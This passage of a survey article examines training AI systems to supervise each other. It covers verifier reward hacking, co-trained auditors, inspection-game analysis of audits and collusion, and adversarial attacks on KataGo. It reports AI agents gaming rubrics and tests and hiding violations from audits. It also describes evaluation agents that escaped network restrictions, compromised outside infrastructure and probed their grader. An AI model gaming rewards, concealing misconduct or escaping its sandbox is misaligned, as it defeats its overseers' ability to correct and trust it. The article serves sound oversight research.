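# Training AI systems to supervise each other: multi-agent reinforcement learning, its evidence and its risks

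## Why train AI systems to supervise other AI systems

Multi-agent reinforcement learning for oversight is a family of training methods in which one AI model does a task, another checks the work, and the result is used to train one or both models. AI safety researchers study it because the usual way of training a language model requires a person or an automated system to tell good work from bad. People can do this for a short summary or a school mathematics problem, but find it much harder for a long proof, a change to a large program, or the work a thousand software agents produce overnight.

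Human supervision of AI systems is limited by both the volume and the difficulty of the work to be checked. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that human evaluation costs more as models reason at greater length and take more steps, and that on tasks at or beyond expert level, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent can act faster than a person can review its actions. Developers therefore let models do much of the grading, and they need to know whether a grader stays reliable once they train another model to score well with it.

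### How a reward trains a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by raising the probability of outputs that received a high reward. The model in training is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs. For example, a developer might want a policy that answers parents' questions about medicines. A parent asks how large one dose is for a child who weighs 18 kilograms, when the label specifies 15 milligrams per kilogram. The policy writes four answers. A short program compares each with the answer key, 270 milligrams, and gives the two that match a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0.

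In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm, the training program turns those rewards into "advantages":

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update makes the right answers somewhat more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Only differences within the group count, so a grader that adds the same bonus to every answer changes nothing. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Both facts affect how much harm a bad grader does.

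The answer key is an example of ground truth, a standard of correctness that does not depend on any model's judgment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check answers against ground truth, and it works well in mathematics and programming.

Suppose a parent asks a model when a fever is a reason to go to hospital. The developer has no answer key for grading the reply. The developer could pay people to compare answers, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses machine labels despite these weaknesses, and a model's judgment supplies the reward. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes the usual ways to instruct the judging model, which include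 a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, and a rubric, a checklist for grading answers.

The policy in this example is the generator, which does the task. The model that checks it is an overseer. Overseers have different names depending on their job. A critic argues about a piece of work, usually by pointing out faults. A judge gives the verdict that sets the reward, and a verifier scores whether an answer is correct.

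Suppose the rubric includes "explains the signs of dehydration", and the judge gives credit to any answer containing the word "dehydration". Eventually the policy produces an answer that uses the word without explaining the signs. The answer earns the point even though it doesn't help the parent, and the training update makes similar answers more likely. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up while the intended result stays the same or gets worse. It can happen whenever there is a gap in the grading and the policy makes enough attempts to hit it, even without any intention to cheat.

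### What happens to a fixed grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how much reward hacking occurs in practice. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. A verifier marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

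The two runs in each domain differed only in the verifier. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both domains, but it costs much more to run, which is partly why cheap verifiers remain a common choice.

The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The verifier's own scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in the medical setting, so the effect does not appear to be limited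 to one small model. Under the strong verifier, the share moved between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained under the weak verifier peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The other policy reached 0.3190 at step 350 and stayed near that score. A developer who watched only the weak verifier's reward would have had no reason to stop training at step 200.

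Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts, and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the verifier inferred something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions across the three types.

A better verifier did not fix the rubric, though. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained under the strong verifier with the model it started from. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the panel scored them lower on factual correctness and relevance, and almost three points lower on a seven-point scale for conciseness.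 About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised them for being wrong or long-winded.

This also affects how to read the HealthBench curves, because HealthBench is itself a rubric and about three quarters of its weight rewards the presence of content. The fall in scores under the weak verifier is good evidence of damage, but the rise under the strong one is weaker evidence that the answers improved. Caution is also warranted because each condition had a single training run and the reference panel consists of models, although its members matched medical and science experts' verdicts about as well as human graders match one another on comparable benchmarks.

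*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that every imperfect grader leads to hacking. The task is to explain access decisions, chosen because a computer can work out the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can calculate which ones settle any given decision. The policy explains a decision, and the true reward is high when the explanation cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

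The researchers then built seven kinds of faulty verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. They also scored everything with the exact verifier, without using those scores for training. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | Its fault | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | None | 0.838 and 0.905 (mean 0.871) |
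| Language-model judge | A model reads off which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |
| Stale policy | One access rule is missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Confuses related features | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821; 0.678 and 0.648; 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons, checks the decision | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for superfluous features | 0.692 |
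| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features would settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The sufficiency verifier is the clearest case of hacking. An explanation can satisfy it by citing nearly every feature, and the policy moved toward doing so; one explanation from late in training cites eight features when three determine the decision. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The outcome-only verifier failed for a different reason. Almost every answer named the right decision, so all the answers in a group often earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

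The judge and the stale policy did no measurable harm. Their scores were inaccurate, but they ranked answers in nearly the right order, which is most of what a GRPO-style update uses. Arunkumar and colleagues measure this with "selection error", the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher. It was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, about chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier. On a similar test, the judge's error was 0.090. The researchers had informally expected the judge to lead to reward hacking because its scores started well above the true values, but this did not happen.

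The evidence from that judge is limited. It only had to list the features an explanation cites, while a program did the rest of the scoring, and it was used in only one run, with a small policy. Deciding whether medical advice is sound is a very different task. The hacking result is better supported. Under the sufficiency verifier, the policy lost true score relative to the control in all ten replication runs. The losses were 0.017 to 0.096, smaller than the loss of about 0.218 in the original runs, and nobody has explained the difference.

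The two studies seem compatible. GPT-4o-mini tended to credit criteria that the panel rejected more often than the reverse, and it was generous toward longer answers, which the policy could easily produce. Under that verifier, the medical answers grew to about four times their original length. A grader with errors of this kind is unreliable for training, but one whose errors don't change how answers are ranked may be fine.

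Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a verifier's rankings before training against it. This is sensible where possible, but an audit needs examples of bad answers, and they already knew to include padded explanations. When the task is open-ended and the policy is more capable than the auditors, nobody knows in advance which tricks to test for. One way to discover them is to train a model to find them.

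### The case for training the grader too

Co-training means training two or more roles so that each one's reward depends on how the others currently behave. It is usually called self-play when a single model, or copies of it, fills the opposing roles.

AI researcher Stephen McAleer argued for co-training a grader in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk that Noam Brown of OpenAI gave on his behalf at a workshop in Singapore in April 2025 (Brown, 2025). In Brown's account of the argument, models become more capable as developers use more computing power for RL, so the methods that keep them aligned must also improve with RL compute. Brown also said where he disagreed with McAleer.

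McAleer rejects two simpler options. A developer could add a little alignment training after the large RL run, but the model might learn to behave well only on tasks that resemble that training and behave as before on others. The developer could also have a smaller, more trustworthy model monitor the larger one, but McAleer expects capable models to outsmart the monitor eventually.

McAleer's own proposal is to do the alignment work during the large RL run, using a grader hardened beforehand. To harden the grader, a generator searches for hacks that the grader misclassifies as honest work, and the grader trains on its errors. The two keep training against each other in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The finished grader would supply rewards in training and monitor the model in use. For tasks without ground truth, McAleer suggests scalable oversight, a set of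 methods that should let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger system. His example is debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge.

Brown thinks more capable agents amplify familiar problems such as reward hacking, and he doubts that high-compute RL creates a fundamentally different one. He also thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is the easier task. If it can, much of the expense of a co-trained grader is unnecessary.

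The rubric study is somewhat at odds with Brown's view. Checking whether an answer contains a listed item looks easier than writing the answer, and the grader, GPT-4o-mini, is hardly a weaker model than Qwen2.5-7B. Even so, the grader increasingly credited answers with items they didn't contain. However, its verdicts were used as the training reward. A monitor whose verdicts never feed back into training faces far less optimization pressure, so Brown's view could hold for monitors even if it fails for graders.

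The talk also includes the caveat that ground truth is needed to tell when the generator has really fooled the proposed grader. The grader could therefore be very robust on tasks with an answer key but unreliable on others, leaving the developer to hope that the skill transfers.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, ran something close to this experiment. They trained two models around a fixed reward model, which had learned from human preferences to score answers. The Hacker earned reward for high scores and for escaping detection. The Auditor learned to tell genuine answers from exploits by reading the reward model's internal activations. The genuine answers used to train it were ones that people preferred and that also passed a ground-truth check for the task. The researchers then froze the Auditor and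 trained a new policy. They multiplied each reward by the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer was genuine, raised to a power that set how severe the penalty was.

With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RL raised sycophancy, the habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects, from 34.1% to 67.6%, compared with 36.4% after RL with the Auditor. On programming tasks, ordinary RL raised the rate of gaming the tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the Auditor the rate was 18.4%, and the model solved slightly more problems on held-out tests. Retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's outputs helped less, with 43.1% sycophancy and 32.3% test gaming, so the adversarial examples were useful on their own, but the Auditor provided a further benefit.

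Beigi and colleagues found that an Auditor's training transferred better between some problems than others. They report scores on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. An Auditor trained on sycophancy scored about as well on padded, overlong answers as one trained on those answers, and the reverse also held, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77. Scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when an Auditor trained on either of these problems was tested on test gaming, or the reverse. All three problems came with some way of checking the result. McAleer's plan depends on Auditors also working on tasks with no such check, which is the hardest case to measure.

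The idea of training models against each other for supervision dates back to at least 2022, when Bricman suggested "oversight leagues" in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a collection of alignment proposals. He reasoned that a capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator, so the evaluator has to improve at least as fast as the agent. In an oversight league, the agent and evaluator would each train against present and past versions of the other, and the evaluator would get extra training to keep it ahead. The design borrows from AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft that trained against a league of opponents.

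Bricman was not very worried about collusion, in which the overseer and the system it oversees settle on behaviour that rewards both and defeats the check, because both cannot win a zero-sum game. That argument no longer applies if the roles share any part of their reward, since the game is then not zero-sum. A deeper difficulty is that the evaluator starts from a limited set of behaviours people approve of. Many different standards fit those examples, and nothing in the contest guarantees that the evaluator will end up with the one people had in mind.

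Ilya Sutskever, of Safe Superintelligence, thinks self-play has ended up roughly as a way for AI systems to supervise each other. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled that self-play had interested him as a way to make models using only computing power and no data. He found the older form too narrow, good mainly for skills like negotiation and strategy, but said self-play "did find a home, but just in a different form". His examples were debate, prover-verifier setups (in which one model writes solutions that another must check), and language-model judges with an incentive to find mistakes. He was describing what he believed others were doing, so his remark is an informed opinion about the direction of the field and provides little evidence about results.

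*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a generator that writes scientific abstracts and a larger judge that trains alongside it. New features in the abstracts fool the judge only until it adapts, but the generator keeps using them. The judge also trains on old outputs so that it does not forget earlier tricks. To test whether the generator had improved more broadly, the researchers used five language-model judges and human evaluators. The generator fooled the humans 55% of the time, up from 44% before training.

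Without an outside check of that kind, a rising reward is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stalls or declines. Each would look better to the other and to nobody else. For any co-training experiment, then, there are three things to find out:

1. Where does the reward come from? An answer key, a program, a person and another model's opinion can all supply it, and a policy can exploit them to very different degrees.
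2. Which roles does the training change? Some experiments train only the generator, some only the overseer, and some both. Beigi and colleagues trained both at first and then froze the Auditor, so their final policy faced a fixed grader after all.
3. Did anyone measure reliability against something outside the loop? That could be held-out ground truth, human experts, or at least judges that took no part in the training. A generator's success rate against its own training partner does not count.

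## The game between a generator and an overseer

Game theory can help predict whether co-training will settle, and where. It treats each role as a player with a set of possible actions and a payoff that depends on what both players do. In co-training, the payoff is the reward. Neither model has to reason about the game, because training favours the actions that have earned more reward against the other player's recent behaviour.

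### Zero-sum games and the minimax objective

Suppose a generator writes advice about medicines and scores a point whenever a mistake gets past the overseer. It can put the mistake in the dose or in the list of side effects, and the overseer has time to check only one. The overseer loses a point for every point the generator scores, so this is a zero-sum game.

A player's best response is the action that gives it the best result, given what the other player is doing. If the overseer always checks the dose, the generator's best response is to put every mistake in the side effects, where the overseer misses them all. The overseer does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If it checks each part half the time, it misses half the mistakes wherever the generator puts them. If the generator also splits its mistakes evenly, the two strategies form an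 equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone.

The overseer's strategy here also solves the minimax problem:

minimise, over the overseer's strategies, the highest error rate that any generator strategy can achieve

John von Neumann proved that in a two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies, the result is the same whichever player has to reveal its strategy first. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) notes that the solutions are exactly the game's equilibria. Generative adversarial networks use a minimax objective to make images, with one network producing them and another learning to tell them from real ones.

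The minimax objective is attractive for oversight because its guarantee covers every strategy in the game, including tricks that no auditor thought to test. McAleer's plan for a hardened grader depends on this coverage. However, the guarantee may be weak. In the medicine example, the best possible overseer still misses half the mistakes.

### A worked inspection game

In the medicine example, the overseer does a fixed amount of checking. In practice, a developer can usually buy more checks and has to decide how many are worth the money. Economists and mathematicians study this decision with inspection games, which they have applied to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

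In the game below, the generator chooses between sound and flawed work. Flawed work takes less effort, so it gives the generator a higher payoff if the overseer doesn't check. Checking lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and always finds any flaw in time, while an unchecked flaw lowers it by 4.

| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work | Generator 1, overseer −1 | Generator 1, overseer 0 |
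| Flawed work | Generator −2, overseer −1 | Generator 2, overseer −4 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer always checks, the generator does sound work, which makes the checks unnecessary. Once the overseer stops checking, the generator does better with flawed work, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player randomises with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

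Let *c* be the probability that the overseer checks the work. Flawed work earns the generator 2 if unchecked and −2 if checked, which averages 2 − 4*c*. Sound work always earns 1, so the average payoffs are equal when *c* = 1/4.

Let *f* be the probability of a flaw. The overseer loses 4*f* on average if it skips the check and 1 if it checks. The two losses are equal when *f* = 1/4.

So the overseer checks a quarter of the work, and a quarter of the work is flawed. About 19% of all work is flawed and gets through, and the overseer loses an average of 1 per piece.

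Changing the generator's payoff for a caught flaw from −2 to −6 halves the amount of checking but does not reduce flaws. Flawed work then earns 2 − 8*c*, which equals 1 when *c* = 1/8. The overseer's payoffs are unchanged, so it is still indifferent at a flaw rate of 1/4. If each check instead reduces the overseer's payoff by only 0.4, the overseer is indifferent when 4*f* = 0.4, and the flaw rate falls to 1/10.

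| Version | Work checked | Work flawed | Flawed work that gets through, as a share of all work | Overseer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 25% | 18.75% | 1 |
| Penalty of −6 | 12.5% | 25% | 21.9% | 1 |
| Check costs 0.4 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.4 |

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general rule that the rate of violations equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a violation, and does not depend on the size of the penalty.

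This is a good argument for low-cost AI checking, as long as the checks work. Suppose a check costs 0.4 but finds only 40% of flaws. Checking then saves the overseer 1.6*f* on average, so the overseer is indifferent between checking and not checking when *f* = 1/4, and the lower cost has not reduced flaws at all. The benefit depends on the cost per flaw found, and a low-cost verifier like the weak one in the rubric experiments can miss many flaws.

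### Committing to a rate of checks

The overseer can instead announce a rate of checking in advance and stick to it. If it checks 26% of the work, flawed work earns an average of 2 − 4 × 0.26 = 0.96, slightly less than sound work, so the generator's best response is to do sound work every time. The overseer's only losses then come from checking, and its average loss falls from 1 to 0.26.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves a general version of this result for two-by-two inspection games and credits the original observation to Michael Maschler. The inspector checks about as often as before, but the violations stop. Penalties also become useful again. With a penalty of −6, the overseer can commit to checking slightly more than one piece in eight, for a loss of about 0.13.

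In a zero-sum game, the overseer would gain nothing from commitment, because by von Neumann's theorem it doesn't matter who moves first. Commitment helps in the inspection game because it avoids most of the waste from outcomes where the overseer loses more than the generator gains. When the overseer checks sound work, it loses 1 and the generator gains nothing. When a flaw gets through, the overseer loses 4 and the generator gains only 1.

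The promise is hard to keep because once the generator does only sound work, each check lowers the overseer's reward by 1 and finds nothing. An overseer that learns from its own reward will then learn to check less, and flawed work will again earn the generator more reward than sound work. A developer can prevent this by taking the decision away from the overseer. For example, the training program could send a random 26% of outputs for checking and keep that rate fixed throughout training.

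A fixed schedule works for how often to check, but a co-trained overseer mostly learns what to look for. It might concentrate on wrong doses this week because the generator has been getting doses wrong. Nobody can write a fixed schedule that covers every kind of flaw, including unknown ones, so what the overseer looks for has to adapt.

### Two learners that chase each other

When both players adapt at once, they may never reach the equilibrium. For example, the players in the original inspection game might follow a simple rule. After each round, each player compares the average payoffs of its two actions and shifts its probabilities toward the better one by a tenth of the difference.

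Suppose 30% of the work is flawed at the start and the overseer checks 25%. Flawed and sound work earn the same, so the generator doesn't change. A check costs 1 and saves an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the overseer raises its rate by a tenth of 0.2, to 27%. In the next round, flawed work earns 0.92 and sound work earns 1. The share of flawed work drops to 29.2%, while checking goes up again, to 29%. Every fourth round looks like this:

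| Round | Work flawed | Work checked |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 32% |
| 8 | 16% | 26% |
| 12 | 23% | 13% |
| 16 | 41% | 22% |

Each player responds to what the other has just done. By round 4, the flaw rate is close to its equilibrium value, but the overseer is still checking heavily in response to earlier flaws, which pushes the flaw rate down further. Checking then starts to look wasteful, and by round 12 the overseer has cut back so much that flaws are rising quickly.

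Other learning rules also produce this behavior. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a broad family of rules in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. They proved that play almost always keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point, even if the two players use different rules from that family. Ishikawa and Fontanari found closed loops in the inspection game itself, in a model with very large populations and continuous learning. The violation rate averaged over a full loop equals the equilibrium rate.

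Those proofs assume continuous learning, but real training moves in steps. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) points out that this makes the loops only approximate. In the table, the swings get larger. The flaw rate starts 5 percentage points from equilibrium and is 16 points away by round 16.

The average offers a developer little reassurance, because the developer releases only one saved version of the model. In the same run, a generator saved at round 8 produces flawed work 16% of the time, and one saved at round 16 does so 41% of the time. Bricman's oversight leagues are one possible remedy, because a player that trains against many past opponents has less reason to overreact to the latest one. Another is to change the learning rule, for instance by adding a gradient step that anticipates the opponent's next move. Neither rules out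 other problems, such as a player forgetting how to beat old tactics or learning nothing because it always wins.

Ishikawa and Fontanari also give a reason to think that penalties do matter. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers. When the penalty was very large, crime nearly always died out. Large penalties make the cycle swing close to zero crime, and in a finite population chance can then remove the last criminal, leaving no criminals for others to copy. Crime also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain, and it survived most often at penalties in between.

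Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, since a policy can't be rewarded for a trick it never tries. But a language model seldom gives any output a probability of exactly zero. Developers shouldn't count on a trick disappearing completely, because even a very rare one could come back if the overseer stops checking for it.

### Random audits of agents that can hide the evidence

The game so far assumes that a check always produces accurate evidence. But an AI agent with access to a computer may be able to edit the logs that an auditor relies on. More generally, training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) argues this using a model of training in which only detected cheating is penalised.

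The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when random audits still deter an agent that can hide its violations. In their model, the overseer commits to an audit rate, and the agent decides whether to break the rules and how much effort to put into hiding it. They start from a standard result in the economics of crime, that inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough. Human offenders' limited wealth limits how much they can be fined, but an AI developer writes the training objective, so it can set the penalty as high as it likes.

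They find that rare audits deter every type of agent under three conditions:

1. Evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it.
2. The agent can't find out before acting whether it will face an audit.
3. The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

To illustrate the first condition, suppose a violation raises the agent's payoff by 1, the penalty is 10, and an audit always exposes a violation the agent doesn't hide. Hiding the evidence lowers that payoff by 0.4, but an audit then has only a 10% chance of exposing the violation.

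With audits of 3% of the work, an open violation earns an average of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a hidden one earns 0.57. The agent therefore doesn't hide its violations, and the overseer catches 3% of them. If the audit rate rises to 10%, an open violation earns nothing on average, but a hidden one still earns 0.5. The agent switches to hiding, and the overseer catches only 1% of violations, a third as many as before, despite auditing more than three times as much work.

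Gans and Holden describe this pattern. Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that continue put more effort into concealment. A falling catch rate could therefore mean either that violations are rarer or that they are better hidden.

In the example, the overseer can still deter the agent by auditing slightly more than 60% of the work, or slightly more than 6% if it also raises the penalty to 100. But if the agent can erase all the evidence by giving up the same 0.4, a hidden violation leaves it with 0.6 at any audit rate and penalty, so more enforcement won't deter it. The developer then has to protect the logs, make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from the violation.

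The second condition matters most when audits are rare. If the agent can give up 0.1 of its reward to find out whether an audit is coming, it can do honest work when one is and cheat openly when one isn't. With a 6% audit rate, this earns it 0.94 − 0.1 = 0.84, whatever the size of the penalty, because the agent never incurs it. The overseer would have to audit at least 90% of the work to make the strategy unprofitable.

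Some common training methods also pose a problem for the third condition. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its actions, and GRPO is an example. If three answers in a group of four are sound and earn 1 each, a flawed fourth answer that nobody checks earns 2, and its advantage after GRPO's rescaling is +1.73. If the overseer catches it, its advantage is −1.73, whether the penalty is −2, −6 or −600. A larger penalty also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which cancels the penalty's added effect.

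In groups like this one, training favours flawed work unless the overseer catches it more than half the time, however severe the penalty. Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, and their break-even rates are 1/4 for a penalty of −2 and 1/8 for a penalty of −6, as in the inspection game. A developer who plans to rely on rare but severe audits should check which version they are using.

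Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to obtain hidden answers by exploiting particular software flaws. Many already had the answers by unauthorised means. They expected a check on how they had got them and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader performed no such check.

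According to Gans and Holden's analysis, the evidence of the main violation survived, but the other two conditions failed. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which meant they would lose only the credit for the task, and because the grader was fixed in advance, they had reason to investigate it. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stopping earned nothing, so an agent that couldn't find a legitimate solution had nothing to lose by cheating. Giving credit for stopping would give such an agent something to lose, without requiring more audits.

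The analysis fits the incident well, but it was written with knowledge of what had happened. It also assumes that the agent correctly understands the odds of an audit. Its advice on evidence and on credit for stopping seems sound even if real agents calculate less carefully, but its precise audit rates depend much more on that assumption.

### When both players can gain

Bricman's reason for not worrying much about collusion holds only in a zero-sum game, and most practical training schemes are not strictly zero-sum. For example, a developer might give both the generator and the overseer a bonus when the finished work passes review, to encourage teamwork.

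Suppose the generator and the overseer each receive a reward of 2 when the overseer approves the work and 0 when it doesn't. Working carefully reduces the generator's reward by 1, and reviewing carefully reduces the overseer's by 1. If both are careful, each ends up with 1. If the generator is careless and the overseer approves everything without looking, each ends up with 2. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone, and both do better than if they were both careful. The developer gets careless, unchecked work with a perfect approval rate.

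This is collusion, and it requires no secret messages or intent. Each model only has to learn what earns it reward. Similarly, two sellers can both profit from high prices at their customers' expense. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, note that language-model pricing agents drift above competitive prices on their own, and they tested several interventions. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under every intervention.

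Rewarding two models for agreeing has a similar weakness. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies two agents that each have a hidden bias. A person wants both to choose the correct action. Penalizing disagreement brings the agents' actions together, but they may agree on the wrong one. The paper constructs a reward that leads both agents very close to the correct action. It works because the designer knows how the two biases are related and can infer both from the remaining disagreement. The paper leaves open what to do when the designer knows of no such relationship, which is the more realistic case.

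An overseer can also cause harm without colluding if its preferences are slightly wrong. Bergemann and colleagues compare a weak monitor that can only approve or reject a stronger agent with one that sets the agent's reward. The monitor that sets the reward can steer the agent very precisely, but toward the action the monitor prefers.

In one of their examples, the monitor has a bias of 0.1, and the agent has a bias of either 0.3 or zero. When the agent is biased 5% of the time, the person's expected loss is 0.0045 if the monitor can only approve or reject, and 0.01 if it sets the reward. When the agent is biased 30% of the time, the losses are 0.027 and 0.01. Letting the monitor set the reward is therefore worthwhile only if the agent is biased often enough.

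Shared interests can also be useful. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an agent that chooses whether to act or ask, and a person who chooses whether to trust it or step in. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent benefits from acting more independently, the person is no worse off. These conditions require the players' incentives to line up closely, roughly as if a single shared score measured what each gains by changing its behaviour. The bonus for passing review lines up the two models' incentives with each other, but not with the developer's.

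People usually respond to collusion with sanctions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests equivalents for AI agents, including reward penalties larger than the gains from collusion and the loss of communication channels or tools. All of these depend on somebody detecting the collusion first. An overseer that is colluding with the generator can't do this, so the detection has to come from outside the pair.

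## Self-play in Go: superhuman play with exploitable gaps

The board game Go is about the most favourable setting for co-training. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A short program can apply the rules and count the score, so the reward is ground truth and there is no judge to fool. The game is also zero-sum, so the players gain nothing by colluding.

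### How a program improves by playing itself

KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. Its creator explains how it learns in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position, suggests promising moves, and estimates who will win. The program then tries those moves and the likely replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

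KataGo's network plays better with search than without it. KataGo therefore plays many games against itself using search, and trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

KataGo trains against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does. It therefore wins about half its games at every stage of training, and the results keep giving it information about which moves were better. A beginner who plays only professionals gets little of this information because they lose every game.

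The drawback is that a copy has the same blind spots. If the network overestimates the safety of a certain kind of group, its opponent does too and doesn't attack. The network then loses no games because of the mistake, so training doesn't correct it. Wu named the program after kata, the martial arts forms that people practise alone, because in self-play it "doesn't really have an opponent other than itself".

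### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

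A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a smaller group with a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wu attributes the weakness to the network's reliance on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves, which rarely appear in its training games.

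This "cyclic" attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

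The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

In ordinary play, even the best humans need a head start to beat KataGo. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* report *South Korean Go Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by settling much of the board early and protecting his lead. *A "Divine" Move beyond AI*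 (Kang, 2026) reports that he also won the third.

### Attempts to close the gap

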